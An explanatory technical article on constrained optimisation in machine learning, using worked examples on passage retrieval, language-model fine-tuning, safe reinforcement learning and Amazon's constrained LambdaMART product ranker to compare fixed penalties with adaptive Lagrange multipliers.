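# Constrained optimisation for secondary targets in ranking and text generation

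## Objectives, limits and multipliers

Constrained optimisation is the study of how to make one quantity as large or as small as possible while keeping others within stated limits. The problem is common in machine learning because people who train models seldom care about only one property. A search system should return passages that are both relevant and short. A chatbot should be helpful but should not explain how to make a poison. The primary objective is the property that training mainly tries to improve, such as relevance or helpfulness. A secondary target is another property the designer wants the output to have, such as brevity or safety.

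A ranking model gives each candidate (a product, a video, a passage of text) a score, and the system shows the candidates with the highest scores. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes an answer by drawing one piece after another. Training either model adjusts its parameters, which may run to billions of numbers, until some measured quantity improves. A secondary target has to be included in that measurement somehow, and a person or an algorithm has to set how much it counts.

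### A weight or a limit

Write f for the loss on the primary objective, a number that falls as the model gets better at its main task. Write g for the secondary quantity, for instance the length of what the model returns. The common recipe adds the two with a weight:

minimise f + c·g

This is a fixed penalty, and c is its penalty coefficient. The designer picks c before training and it does not move afterwards.

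The alternative states the target as a requirement:

minimise f subject to g ≤ ε

The number ε is the constraint level, which papers also call a bound, a budget or a threshold. A solution that meets every constraint is feasible. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that under a constraint, g must meet its limit but is no longer optimised, so an infeasible solution is rejected however good its f. They argue that non-negotiable requirements belong in constraints and soft preferences in penalties. The limit ε also has different units from the coefficient c. A designer who wants at most 300 words sets ε to 300, whereas c is in units of relevance per word, and hardly anyone has an intuition for how much relevance a word is worth.

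A small example shows that the two recipes can also give different answers. Suppose a retriever, a system that looks up passages in answer to a query, can return passage A (relevance 0.90, 500 words), passage B (relevance 0.70, 300 words) or passage C (relevance 0.60, 100 words), and the limit is 300 words. Let f be relevance with its sign reversed, so that it falls as relevance rises, and measure g in hundreds of words. The answer to the constrained problem is B, which just fits the limit, because A is too long and C is less relevant than B.

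Now try a fixed penalty. Each passage scores its relevance minus c for every 100 words, and the retriever returns the highest scorer.

| Passage | Relevance | Words | Score at c = 0.04 | Score at c = 0.075 | Score at c = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.70 | 300 | 0.58 | 0.475 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.60 | 100 | 0.56 | 0.525 | 0.49 |

No value of c makes the retriever return B, because B can't outscore both A and C at the same c. B outscores A only if 0.70 − 3c exceeds 0.90 − 5c, which requires c above 0.10. B outscores C only if 0.70 − 3c exceeds 0.60 − c, which requires c below 0.05. As c grows, the retriever returns A until c reaches 0.075, where A and C tie, and returns C above that, so the length of the result drops from 500 words to 100 and is never 300.

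Plotting the passages' relevance against their length shows why. The straight line from C to A passes through 0.75 at 300 words, and B lies below it at 0.70. Choosing a coefficient amounts to choosing the slope of a ruler and lowering it onto the plot until it touches a point. The ruler can touch A, C or both, but it cannot reach B, which sits in a dent between them. Ramirez and colleagues give the general rule that, on non-convex problems, a weighted sum reaches only the trade-offs on the convex envelope, the line that bridges such dents.

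"Convex" here means roughly that blending two permitted solutions gives another permitted solution that does at least as well as the average of the two. If B's relevance had been 0.80, B would have been above the line, and every coefficient between 0.05 and 0.10 would have selected it.

### The Lagrangian and the price of a limit

The usual way to solve a constrained problem still involves a weight. It builds the Lagrangian,

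f + λ(g − ε)

in which λ, the multiplier, is a weight that may not be negative. With several constraints there is one such term for each, with its own multiplier. (Papers also say "dual variable".) The expression looks like the fixed penalty with a constant taken off, and for any given λ it does pick the same passage as a penalty with c = λ. What has changed is that λ is no longer given. The solver minimises over the model's parameters and maximises over λ.

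This encodes the constraint because, for a fixed passage, the Lagrangian's maximum over λ depends on whether the passage is within the length limit. If the passage is too long, g − ε is positive and the Lagrangian grows without bound as λ increases. If the passage is short enough, λ(g − ε) is never positive, so the maximum is f, reached at λ = 0 or at any λ when g = ε. Minimising this maximum over passages therefore excludes every infeasible passage and compares the feasible ones on f alone, which is the original constrained problem.

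The multiplier can be read as a price. The course notes *Lagrange dual problem* describe a firm that may exceed a limit if it pays a fixed amount per unit of excess, and that can sell any unused part of the limit at the same rate. With a multiplier of 0.075 per 100 words, passage A is 200 words over the limit, so its score falls by 0.15, from 0.90 to 0.75. Passage C is 200 words under, so its score rises by 0.15, from 0.60 to 0.75. Passage B is at the limit, so its score stays at 0.70.

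Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price, because it shows what a slightly looser limit would be worth. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, shows that when the problem is well behaved, the best multiplier equals the rate at which the best attainable value improves as the limit loosens. If the multiplier is large, tightening the limit would make that value much worse, and if it is small, loosening the limit would improve the value only a little.

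When a limit has room to spare, its multiplier is zero. If the limit in the example is raised to 600 words, A fits with 100 words left over. Raising the limit further would gain nothing, so the best multiplier is 0. The formal condition, called complementary slackness, is that λ(g − ε) = 0 at the optimum, so either the multiplier is zero or the quantity is exactly at its limit. If a multiplier settles at zero, a designer can conclude that the model would have met the constraint anyway.

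### Averages, single results and the duality gap

Suppose the retriever tosses a fair coin and returns A on heads and C on tails, instead of always returning the same passage. Average relevance is (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75, which is 0.05 higher than B's, and average length is (500 + 100)/2 = 300 words, which meets the limit. But half the time the retriever returns A, which exceeds the limit by 200 words.

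Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. If the passages go into a language model priced by the word, the bill depends on the average length, and the coin is better than B. If they go into a box on a screen that holds 300 words, half of them will not fit. An average constraint limits the mean of g over all inputs, so individual inputs may exceed the limit. A pointwise constraint limits g for each input separately. The coin satisfies the 300-word limit as an average constraint but not as a pointwise one.

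The same figures can be used to measure how far the Lagrangian falls short when only one passage can be chosen. For each multiplier λ ≥ 0, take the highest score among the passages after adding the constraint term. A scores 0.90 − 2λ, B scores 0.70 for every λ, and C scores 0.60 + 2λ. The constraint term never lowers a feasible passage's score, so the highest score is at least the relevance of the best feasible passage. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the constrained problem's best value. The lowest bound is 0.75, at λ = 0.075. The best feasible passage has relevance 0.70, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the constrained problem's best value, is 0.05.

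The bound holds for every problem. A zero gap is a stronger property, which convex problems usually have. Boyd and Vandenberghe give a standard sufficient condition, due to Slater: the problem is convex and some solution strictly satisfies the limits. Neural network training is not convex in the parameters, so this guarantee does not apply.

Operations researchers knew of this difficulty long before deep learning. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that multipliers work for any set of choices and any real-valued functions of them, smooth or not. He called the method "fail-safe" because it may find no solution, but any solution it finds is correct. Among the three passages, the retriever returns A at a multiplier of 0.06 and C at 0.09. A is the best passage of 500 words or fewer, and C is the best of 100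 words or fewer. The retriever does not return the best passage of 300 words or fewer at any multiplier.

Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, addressed the cases where no suitable multiplier exists. They let the solver assign probabilities to the choices and replaced the objective and the limits with their expected values. The problem then becomes a linear programme, which standard methods solve exactly, and the optimum needs at most one more choice than there are constraints. With a single limit on word count, that means two passages, here A and C. They add that where random choice has a legitimate interpretation, the problem should have been written in terms of expectations from the start. On that view, the gap of 0.05 comes from requiring the same passage every time, not from a defect in the multiplier, and a designer who does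 not need that requirement should drop it.

Random choice is unnecessary when there are many queries. With 1,000 queries that all offer the same three passages, the retriever can return A for 500 of them and C for the other 500, and the average is exactly 300 words. With three queries, it can return A, B and C once each, for an average relevance of about 0.733, and the gap per query shrinks from 0.05 to a third of that. Averaging over many inputs shrinks this gap, which is one reason to expect average constraints to be easier to solve than pointwise ones, whether or not they are the right requirements.

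A model can meet a limit on average while violating it badly on some subset of inputs, likely those that are hard or rare in the training data. For example, a limit on average harm does not control which users receive the harmful answers. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) addresses this weakness in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a narrower task. Its method gives every training example its own constraint and multiplier, whereas an average constraint has one multiplier for the whole data set.

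That remedy brings the dents back, because each example must now meet its limit on its own. Hounie and colleagues therefore use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term on the violation. The penalty for an excess of 200 words is then more than twice the penalty for an excess of 100, and with a large enough quadratic term B can be selected.

### How the multiplier moves

Nobody knows the right price beforehand. Training finds it by feedback, with the rule

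λ ← max(0, λ + η·(g − ε))

If the output exceeds the limit, the multiplier increases in proportion to the excess. If the output is below the limit, the multiplier decreases, but never below zero. The dual step size is η. If η = 0, the multiplier stays at its starting value, and the method is again a fixed penalty.

We apply the rule to the three passages, starting from λ = 0.05, with η = 0.01 per 100 words of excess. At each step the retriever returns the passage that scores best at the current λ.

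| Step | λ before | Passage | Excess in words | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | A | +200 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.07 | A | +200 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.09 | C | −200 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.07 | A | +200 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | C | −200 | 0.07 |

From the second step on, the choice alternates between A, which is 200 words over the limit, and C, which is 200 words under it. B is never chosen, yet the average length approaches the 300-word limit. Each change in λ is η times the excess, so the total excess over a run is the net change in λ divided by η, provided that λ has not hit zero. After 100 steps, λ has gone from 0.05 to 0.09, which makes a total excess of 400 words and an average length of 304. After 1,000 steps, the average is 300.4. As long as λ stays within a fixed range, the average excess approaches zero as the run gets longer.

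A smaller step does not stop the alternation. With η = 0.001, the retriever returns A thirteen times in a row while the multiplier λ rises. After that, λ moves only between 0.074 and 0.076, but the returned passage still alternates between 500 words and 100. If B had relevance 0.80, as in the other version, the retriever would select it for any λ between 0.05 and 0.10. Its excess is zero, so λ would then stay constant.

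Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, analyse this process as a game in which one side chooses the model and the other chooses the multipliers. A pure equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would change, and the game with the three passages has none. When the multiplier is below 0.075, the choice is A and the multiplier rises. When it is above 0.075, the choice is C and the multiplier falls. At exactly 0.075, choosing either passage moves it away. The paper's counterexample is continuous, with an objective curved so that the best response to any multipliers lies at a corner of a rectangle, while all four corners are infeasible. The game has an equilibrium if the model side may mix its choices. For the three passages, this is the even mixture of A and C with a multiplier of 0.075.

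Their algorithm keeps the models from all the steps and draws one at random for each input. Keeping thousands of neural networks is impractical, but they prove that a mixture of at most m + 1 models does as well, where m is the number of constraints. Brooks and Geoffrion had found the same number for allocation problems. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), by Cotter, Jiang and several co-authors, adds algorithms that find such mixtures approximately. Most practitioners still keep only one model, usually a late one. In the example, that would be A or C, depending on whether training stopped on an even or an odd step.

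How often this spoils real training is an empirical question. The example is an extreme case because the retriever jumps straight to the best passage at every step, whereas a neural network changes a little at a time and averages over many inputs. Cotter and colleagues warn against expecting the standard method to converge reliably on non-convex problems. Ramirez and colleagues accept that it can oscillate or diverge, but report that the plain version often works well enough, and recommend damping the multiplier's movements when it does not.

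The rule needs only a measurement of g, whereas training a network by gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in the parameters would alter the loss. A count or a proportion, such as the number of words in a passage or the share of requests that a model refuses, doesn't provide this information because a small change in the parameters usually leaves it the same. Cotter and colleagues therefore train the model on a smooth approximation of g and update the multiplier with the true count. The multiplier then rises until the real requirement is met, even if the smooth version approximates it poorly.

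A multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign that no model can satisfy the constraint. If some solution meets the limit with a margin, the analysis by Cotter and colleagues shows that the multiplier's average is at most about the range of the objective divided by that margin. For the three passages this gives 0.30 divided by 200 words, or 0.15 per 100 words. If the limit were 50 words, even C would exceed it, and λ would rise by at least 0.005 at every step without end. Even when the multiplier settles, the limit can still fail on new inputs, because the rule updates the multiplier using only the training data.

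### Scorers and distances for language models

Unlike word counts, helpfulness and harm are hard to measure, so developers of language models usually train additional models to estimate them. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for more helpful answers. A cost model does the same for harm, with higher numbers for more harmful answers. A limit on harm then becomes a limit on the cost model's average output, so it can be no more reliable than that model's estimates.

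Training against such scores can change a language model greatly, sometimes leading it to produce odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore compare it with a reference model, the model as it was before the new training. They usually measure the difference between the two models' probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new model p and a reference model q, this is the sum of p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)) over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

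Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, and training shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the order matters. In a constrained problem, KL divergence can be a limit on how far training may go, or it can be the primary objective. It is the objective in the safety task of Hounie and colleagues, where training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model while constraints govern when it must refuse.

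## Small test problems that compare fixed weights with adaptive multipliers

Much of the argument for constraints over fixed penalties rests on problems small enough to solve on paper or in a few minutes on one graphics card. Ramirez and colleagues make three claims. First, on a non-convex problem, as with the three passages, there may be no coefficient that gives the constrained solution. Second, because a coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a level, a designer has to find a usable value by trial and error, and each trial takes a full training run. Third, a team can lower a coefficient and weaken a requirement without anybody noticing. The paper proves the first claim, supports the second with experiments, and only argues for the third.

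The criticism applies only to fixed weights on the whole secondary quantity. The paper exempts classical penalty methods, which penalise only the excess over a limit.

### A curve with no usable coefficient

For the proof, Ramirez and colleagues use an example adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova (2021). The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x the limit allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, the solution is π/6 (about 0.524), where cos x is about 0.866.

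A fixed penalty minimises cos x + c·sin x instead. The second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative throughout the interval, so the minimum is at an endpoint. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is therefore at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is far below the limit but cos x has its worst value, 1.

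| x | cos x | sin x | Sum at c = 0.577 | Sum at c = 1 | Sum at c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π/6 (the solution) | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1.155 | 1.366 | 1.616 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.577 | 1 | 1.5 |

The table includes the coefficient 0.577 because it is the correct multiplier for this limit, from the formula ε/√(1 − ε²). Using it as a fixed weight does not help, because the solution is then the highest point on the curve, while the penalty method searches for the lowest.

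Plotted against each other, sin x and cos x trace a quarter circle that bulges away from the corner where both would be small. A straight line moved in from that corner can first touch the arc only at its ends. Every point between the ends is in a dent, as passage B was in the earlier example. The best bound that any multiplier gives is 1 − ε, or 0.5, and the true optimum is 0.866, so the duality gap is about 0.37.

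Adapting the multiplier is not enough either. Ramirez and colleagues report that, with the plain update rule, x either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at one end of its range, depending on ε. At x = 0 there is slack in the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero. The slope of cos x is also zero there, so gradient descent does not move x. At x = π/2 the limit is violated and the multiplier grows without bound, but the slope of sin x is zero, so the multiplier has no effect on x however large it gets.

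### Damping the multiplier

The plain rule keeps a running total of past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. Its weakness is that the multiplier peaks too late. If the measured quantity starts above its limit, the total keeps growing until the quantity falls to the limit. The multiplier is then too high, so the quantity drops well below the limit, and the total takes many more steps to come down.

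Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, proposed borrowing the rest of a standard industrial controller. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative: the multiplier responds to the current excess, to the running total and to how fast the quantity is changing. Dropping the derivative term leaves PI control:

λ = max(0, K_I · (sum of excesses so far) + K_P · (current excess))

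The K_P term shrinks as soon as the excess does, and it turns negative once the quantity is under the limit. This lowers the multiplier before the running total has had time to fall.

Ramirez and colleagues used PI control to solve the sine problem at every limit from 0.1 to 0.8, in increments of 0.1. They set the dual step size to 0.3 and the weight on the current excess to 12, and ran 1,000 steps from x = 0.5.

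They cite a result that PI updates are equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, with K_P as the weight on the quadratic term. This makes it possible to calculate how much damping the problem needs. At the solution for ε = 0.5, the ordinary Lagrangian has a curvature of −1.155, so the point is a local maximum. The quadratic term adds 0.75·K_P to the curvature. Once K_P exceeds about 1.54, the point becomes a local minimum, where gradient descent can settle. For a general limit ε, the threshold is (1 − ε²)^(−3/2), which gives 4.6 at ε = 0.8 and just over 12 at ε = 0.9. By this calculation, the setting that worked at all eight limits would have been slightly too weak at ε = 0.9.

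That matters for the most practical objection to constraints, which is that they replace one hyperparameter with several. Ramirez and colleagues admit that damping adds hyperparameters and that having to tune them for every new problem puts people off. They reply that choosing a damping weight badly means solving the right problem poorly, while choosing a coefficient badly means solving a different problem. The sine example supports this in one respect, because x converges to the solution from nearby starting points for any K_P above the threshold, while no value of c leads there. But nobody knows the threshold for a large neural network, and a run with too little damping may well end outside the limit, just like a run with a poor coefficient.

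The proof doesn't show how often real problems look like this. A designer can't check in advance, because finding out whether the trade-off curve has a dent at the required level means solving the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues point to physics-informed neural networks, which researchers train to satisfy the equations of a physical system. Those equations usually enter the loss with fixed weights, and they write that the solution typically either violates the equations or satisfies them but performs much worse. A dent would produce this result, but a badly chosen weight on a convex curve would produce much the same one.

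### Searching for a coefficient

Even when a good coefficient exists, finding it can be difficult. Ramirez and colleagues measured this difficulty on a classification task with 400 points in two dimensions, half in class 0 and half in class 1. A straight line can separate the classes perfectly. The constraint requires the model's predicted probability of class 0 to average at least 70% over the points. Since only half the points belong to that class, this requirement conflicts with accuracy.

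The experiment used each of 20 values twice, once as a penalty coefficient and once as a dual step size. The values were zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, spaced at roughly equal ratios. Six of these values show the pattern.

| Value | As coefficient: average probability of class 0 | Accuracy | As dual step size: average probability of class 0 | Accuracy | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
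| 0.0001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 50.3% | 99.75% | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% | 1.63 |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% | 1.83 |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.50% | 70.0% | 84.25% | 1.83 |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% | 1.83 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% | 1.83 |

None of the 20 coefficients came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. Those 15 range from about 0.002 to 100, more than four orders of magnitude. The other five raised the multiplier too slowly. The excess starts at 20 percentage points, so a step size of 0.0001 can raise the multiplier by at most 0.0001 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 0.2 over the 10,000 updates, and it needs to reach 1.83.

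The 84% accuracy of the constrained model and the 74% of the nearest penalised model are not quite comparable, because the penalised model overshot the target probability, reaching 75%, and lost accuracy by doing so. The count of zero out of 20 also depends on the grid. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a working coefficient between 1 and 2.15. Under the plain rule, without damping, their multiplier settled at 1.83, so the solution is probably a local minimum of the penalised loss at that weight rather than a maximum, and a fixed coefficient of 1.83 would probably reach it. If so, this task is evidence about how much searching it takes to find a working coefficient, not about whether a solution is reachable.

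The conditions also favoured the multiplier. The model is linear, and each update used all 400 points, so the measured excess was exact. Large networks are trained on small random batches, which make the measured excess noisy. According to the paper, this noise is one of the obstacles to making constrained training routine.

Ramirez and colleagues used sparsity to show how many full training runs a search for a penalty coefficient can take. A sparse network has many connections switched off, which saves memory and computation. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most 50% of its weights active, to within one percentage point. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Five further runs, each halving the interval on a logarithmic scale, gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%. The search took seven runs in total,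 and the final result was within the tolerance but still above 50%. For comparison, they cite earlier work, by a group that included two of them, in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run.

They write that the overshoot at a coefficient of 1 reduced performance, but their figures do not support this. Training accuracy was 99.97% with a quarter of the weights active and stayed between 99.96% and 100% across the runs. A designer who only needed to get under 50% active weights could have stopped after the first two runs and kept a smaller network. The objection that a fixed penalty is often an adequate baseline therefore holds here. The search is worthwhile only when overshooting does substantial harm to performance, as it plainly did in the classification task.

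Adaptive multipliers add little training time per run. The median rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds for the classifier (5.2%) and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes for the sparse network (1.6%). Over five runs, these differences are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. For the sparse network, seven fixed-weight runs take 57 minutes and one constrained run takes 8.30, so almost all the saving comes from doing fewer runs. The saving grows with the number of requirements, because testing 20 values for each of two fixed coefficients means trying 400 combinations, while two multipliers adjust within the same run.

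### Weakening a requirement unnoticed

The remaining claim is about how engineers use these methods. Ramirez and colleagues imagine a classifier that must have no gap in its treatment of two groups. With a fixed penalty, an engineer can lower the coefficient, gain some accuracy, describe the change as hyperparameter tuning and report only the accuracy. Under a constraint, the same engineer would have to raise the permitted gap above zero, in units that a reviewer understands.

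A written limit does make this harder to hide, but a team can write down a limit whichever way it trains. If the specification sets a maximum of 2%, the team can test the finished model against it whether a multiplier or a grid search produced the model. The constrained formulation has a modest but useful advantage, which is that training cannot start until somebody has supplied the number. Even a stated limit may not be met exactly. Several of the 15 successful classifiers have averages of 69.93% to 69.99%, just under the required 70%. Practitioners usually tolerate such shortfalls, and a designer who can't can train against a slightly stricter level.

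Some quantities have no natural limit. If a designer would accept a 310-word passage that was much better than the 300-word alternative, a weight expresses that preference more faithfully than a cut-off. Ramirez and colleagues agree, and they say the same of proxy measures with no clear threshold. Their argument therefore applies only after someone has decided that the limit is real.

The guarantee also covers only the training data, on which Ramirez and colleagues measured all of these results. The share of active weights is a property of the network, so it stays at 50.5% whatever the input, but the average predicted probability depends on the inputs and can fall below 70% on a new sample. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that requirements enforced through penalties need not generalise any better. That is a fair reply in a comparison with penalties, but people will rely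 on a constraint to hold at its stated level, so it still needs to be checked on new data.

### Multipliers in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model's behaviour determines the data it learns from. An agent acts in an environment, collects rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent also incurs costs, such as for collisions, and the aim is to maximise the total reward (the return) while keeping the average cost below a limit.

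Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared adaptive multipliers with the best fixed one in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated robot on a flat plane had to circle, reach a goal, press a button or push a box, with a cost limit of 25. To find the best fixed multiplier for each task, they trained agents at about 25 values with ten random seeds each, roughly 250 runs of ten million time steps, and looked for the value at which the cost curve crossed the limit. That value differed from task to task, and return dropped quickly above it.

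The plain update rule, starting from a multiplier of 0.001, matched the best fixed multiplier on the circle and goal tasks and earned higher returns on the button and push tasks, although in theory the best fixed multiplier should be unbeatable. Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. With a multiplier near zero, the agent first learns to earn rewards and then gives some up to get under the limit, whereas an agent with a fixed weight is cautious from the start and improves more slowly. Training had not fully converged on the push task, so part of the advantage there may come from faster learning.

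Non-convex regions in the trade-off curve are unlikely to explain the result. Spoor and colleagues cite a theorem by Paternain and colleagues that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, so in principle the right fixed weight leads to the right answer. They also found that return and cost traded off along an almost straight line. On such a line, a small change in the weight can move the best solution from one end to the other, which may be why the fixed weight had to be so exact.

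They then compared the plain rule with PI control. They recorded the best return the agent achieved within the limit and how often it was over the limit after first reaching it.

| Task | Plain rule: best return | Time over the limit | PI control: best return | Time over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | – |
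| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PI control made the multiplier's path smoother on all four tasks but cut violations on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PI control moves the stability problem into the choice of controller settings rather than solving it. They tried only one configuration, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001, while the plain rule had a step size of 0.035, so the comparison changed both the multiplier's speed and its damping. On the goal task, the PI multiplier may have been too slow, as the multiplier was with the smallest step sizes in the classification task.

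Other results on PID control are also mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported that it improved performance and reduced sensitivity to hyperparameters on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain updates, even after considerable tuning. When a simulated car had to reach a goal, average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the costliest one per cent of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists oscillation and frequent violations among the faults of both PID and plain updates, and reports up to 74% fewer violations with a more elaborate controller. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes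 these problems to the agent's behaviour changing faster than the multiplier can follow, which makes the penalty too weak for a while and then too strong. Its method adds a quadratic penalty because that responds to a violation immediately.

The dual step size is also harder to tune here than it was on 400 points. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the software Spoor and colleagues used, warns that a large step size or starting multiplier can lead to low reward and a small one to constraint violations, and that users often struggle to find a compromise. So the claim that a step size is easy to tune holds when training can measure the excess exactly, but is doubtful when the measurement is noisy and the agent's behaviour keeps changing. Even so, a designer who uses the multiplier does not need the 250-run search.

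Under the plain rule, the agents were over the limit between a fifth and almost half of the time after first reaching it. This is expected when a cost hovers around its limit, and it makes the choice of which version to keep important. Spoor and colleagues suggest deploying the best-performing version found during training, arguing that these methods only approach a limit gradually and were never meant to enforce it at every step. But picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones, so a version whose measured cost was under 25 during training may exceed 25 in new episodes. The designer should measure its cost again before using it.

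## Amazon product search with limits on several ranking costs

A shop's search engine learns mainly from purchases, so it gives the highest ranks to the products customers are most likely to buy. The shop usually has other goals too, such as showing products with a subscriber benefit near the top, or keeping a cheap zirconium ring out of the results for "diamond ring". Teams have long balanced these goals by tuning weights by hand. In *Multi-objective Relevance Ranking*, Momma, Bagheri Garakani and Sun (2019), all at Amazon, replaced the weights with limits. They believed they were the first to put explicit constraints into this kind of ranker.

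### How the ranker learns

The usual score for a ranked list is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each relevant product adds a gain divided by log₂(1 + position), and the sum is divided by the sum for the ideal order, so a perfect score is 1. If a customer bought one of three products shown, NDCG is 1 when that product is first, 0.63 when it is second and 0.5 when it is third.

NDCG, like a word count, usually stays the same when the model changes a little. LambdaMART, the method that Momma and colleagues extended, therefore trains on a smooth cost over pairs of products. If product i should rank above product j, the pair costs

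|ΔNDCG| · log(1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

where s_i and s_j are the scores and ΔNDCG is the change in NDCG if the two products swapped places. (The full formula also has a constant that sets the steepness.) The cost falls as i's score pulls ahead of j's. The weight |ΔNDCG| makes the top of the list count most. If the purchased product is third of three, swapping it with the first changes NDCG by 0.5, and swapping it with the second changes it by only 0.13.

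The scores come from decision trees, each of which tests a few features of the product and the query and outputs a number. Boosting adds these trees one at a time. For every product, the algorithm computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in the product's score would alter the total cost. It fits a new tree to the direction that lowers the cost and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the scores. The "Lambda" in LambdaMART refers to these gradients, not to multipliers. Patel and Patel (2026), in *EvoRank*, still call LambdaMART the standard method for ranking with tabular features.

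### One multiplier update per tree

The same pairwise cost can measure other properties. If the label is "carries a subscriber benefit" instead of "bought", the cost is low when products with the benefit are near the top. The constrained problem is then

minimise C_purchase subject to C_t ≤ b_t for every secondary target t

where b_t is the constraint level. Each C_t is a sum over all searches, so these are average constraints.

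Take one target, with cost C and bound b. The augmented Lagrangian that Momma and colleagues use adds to the ordinary one a charge for moving the multiplier λ away from its previous value:

C_purchase + λ(C − b) − (λ − λ_prev)²/(2μ)

The constant μ determines how cheaply the multiplier can move. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives C − b = (λ − λ_prev)/μ, and since λ may not be negative, the update is

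λ = max(0, λ_prev + μ(C − b))

This is the usual update rule with μ as the dual step size. When the updated λ is positive, substituting it back gives C_purchase + λ_prev(C − b) + (μ/2)(C − b)². The quadratic term on violation provides damping, much as PI control does. It adds almost no computation, because the gradient of the whole expression is the gradient of C_purchase plus the updated λ times the gradient of C.

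At each step, the algorithm adds the purchase gradient to the secondary gradients, each weighted by its current multiplier, and fits one tree to the sum. It then recomputes the secondary costs with the new scores and updates every multiplier once. It updates the multipliers after every tree, rather than training to convergence first as a textbook solver would, because each extra tree slows down every search and a production ranker must keep the number of trees small.

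Momma and colleagues also set a constraint's multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint holds, instead of letting it decline gradually. Suppose an early tree leaves a cost 0.02 above its bound. With μ at 10,000, the multiplier rises by 200, and purchases have almost no influence on the next trees. If the cost then stays 0.001 below the bound, the ordinary rule lowers the multiplier by only 10 per tree, so it takes 20 trees to return to zero. Resetting it immediately avoids this delay, and in preliminary tests it gave better results for purchases and for the secondary targets.

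The drawback is that the multiplier no longer measures how much the limit holds back the primary objective, because the shortcut removes it whenever the cost dips below the bound, even if the limit is still holding that objective back. In the run that Momma and colleagues plot, the costs drop well under their bounds within a few trees and creep back up, and then the multipliers switch on again. *Multi-objective Ranking via Constrained Optimization* (Momma, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2020) gives the ordinary rule without the shortcut.

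### Turning a business goal into a bound

A bound on a pairwise ranking cost is hard to choose directly, unlike a word limit. Momma and colleagues found their bounds through a pilot study on 20,000 searches, half for training and half held out. The study's two secondary targets were popular products of good quality for a certain group of customers, such as subscribers, and products with a basic extra benefit for that group.

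They first trained a model without constraints. Its training costs were 0.038 for popular products and 0.047 for the benefit. They then set both bounds at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% below those costs, and trained a model at each of these six levels for four values of μ. Counting the models that met both bounds gives this picture:

| μ | Met both bounds in training (of 6) | Met both on held-out searches (of 6) | Largest training shortfall, in percentage points of cost reduction |
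|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 6 | 1.0 |

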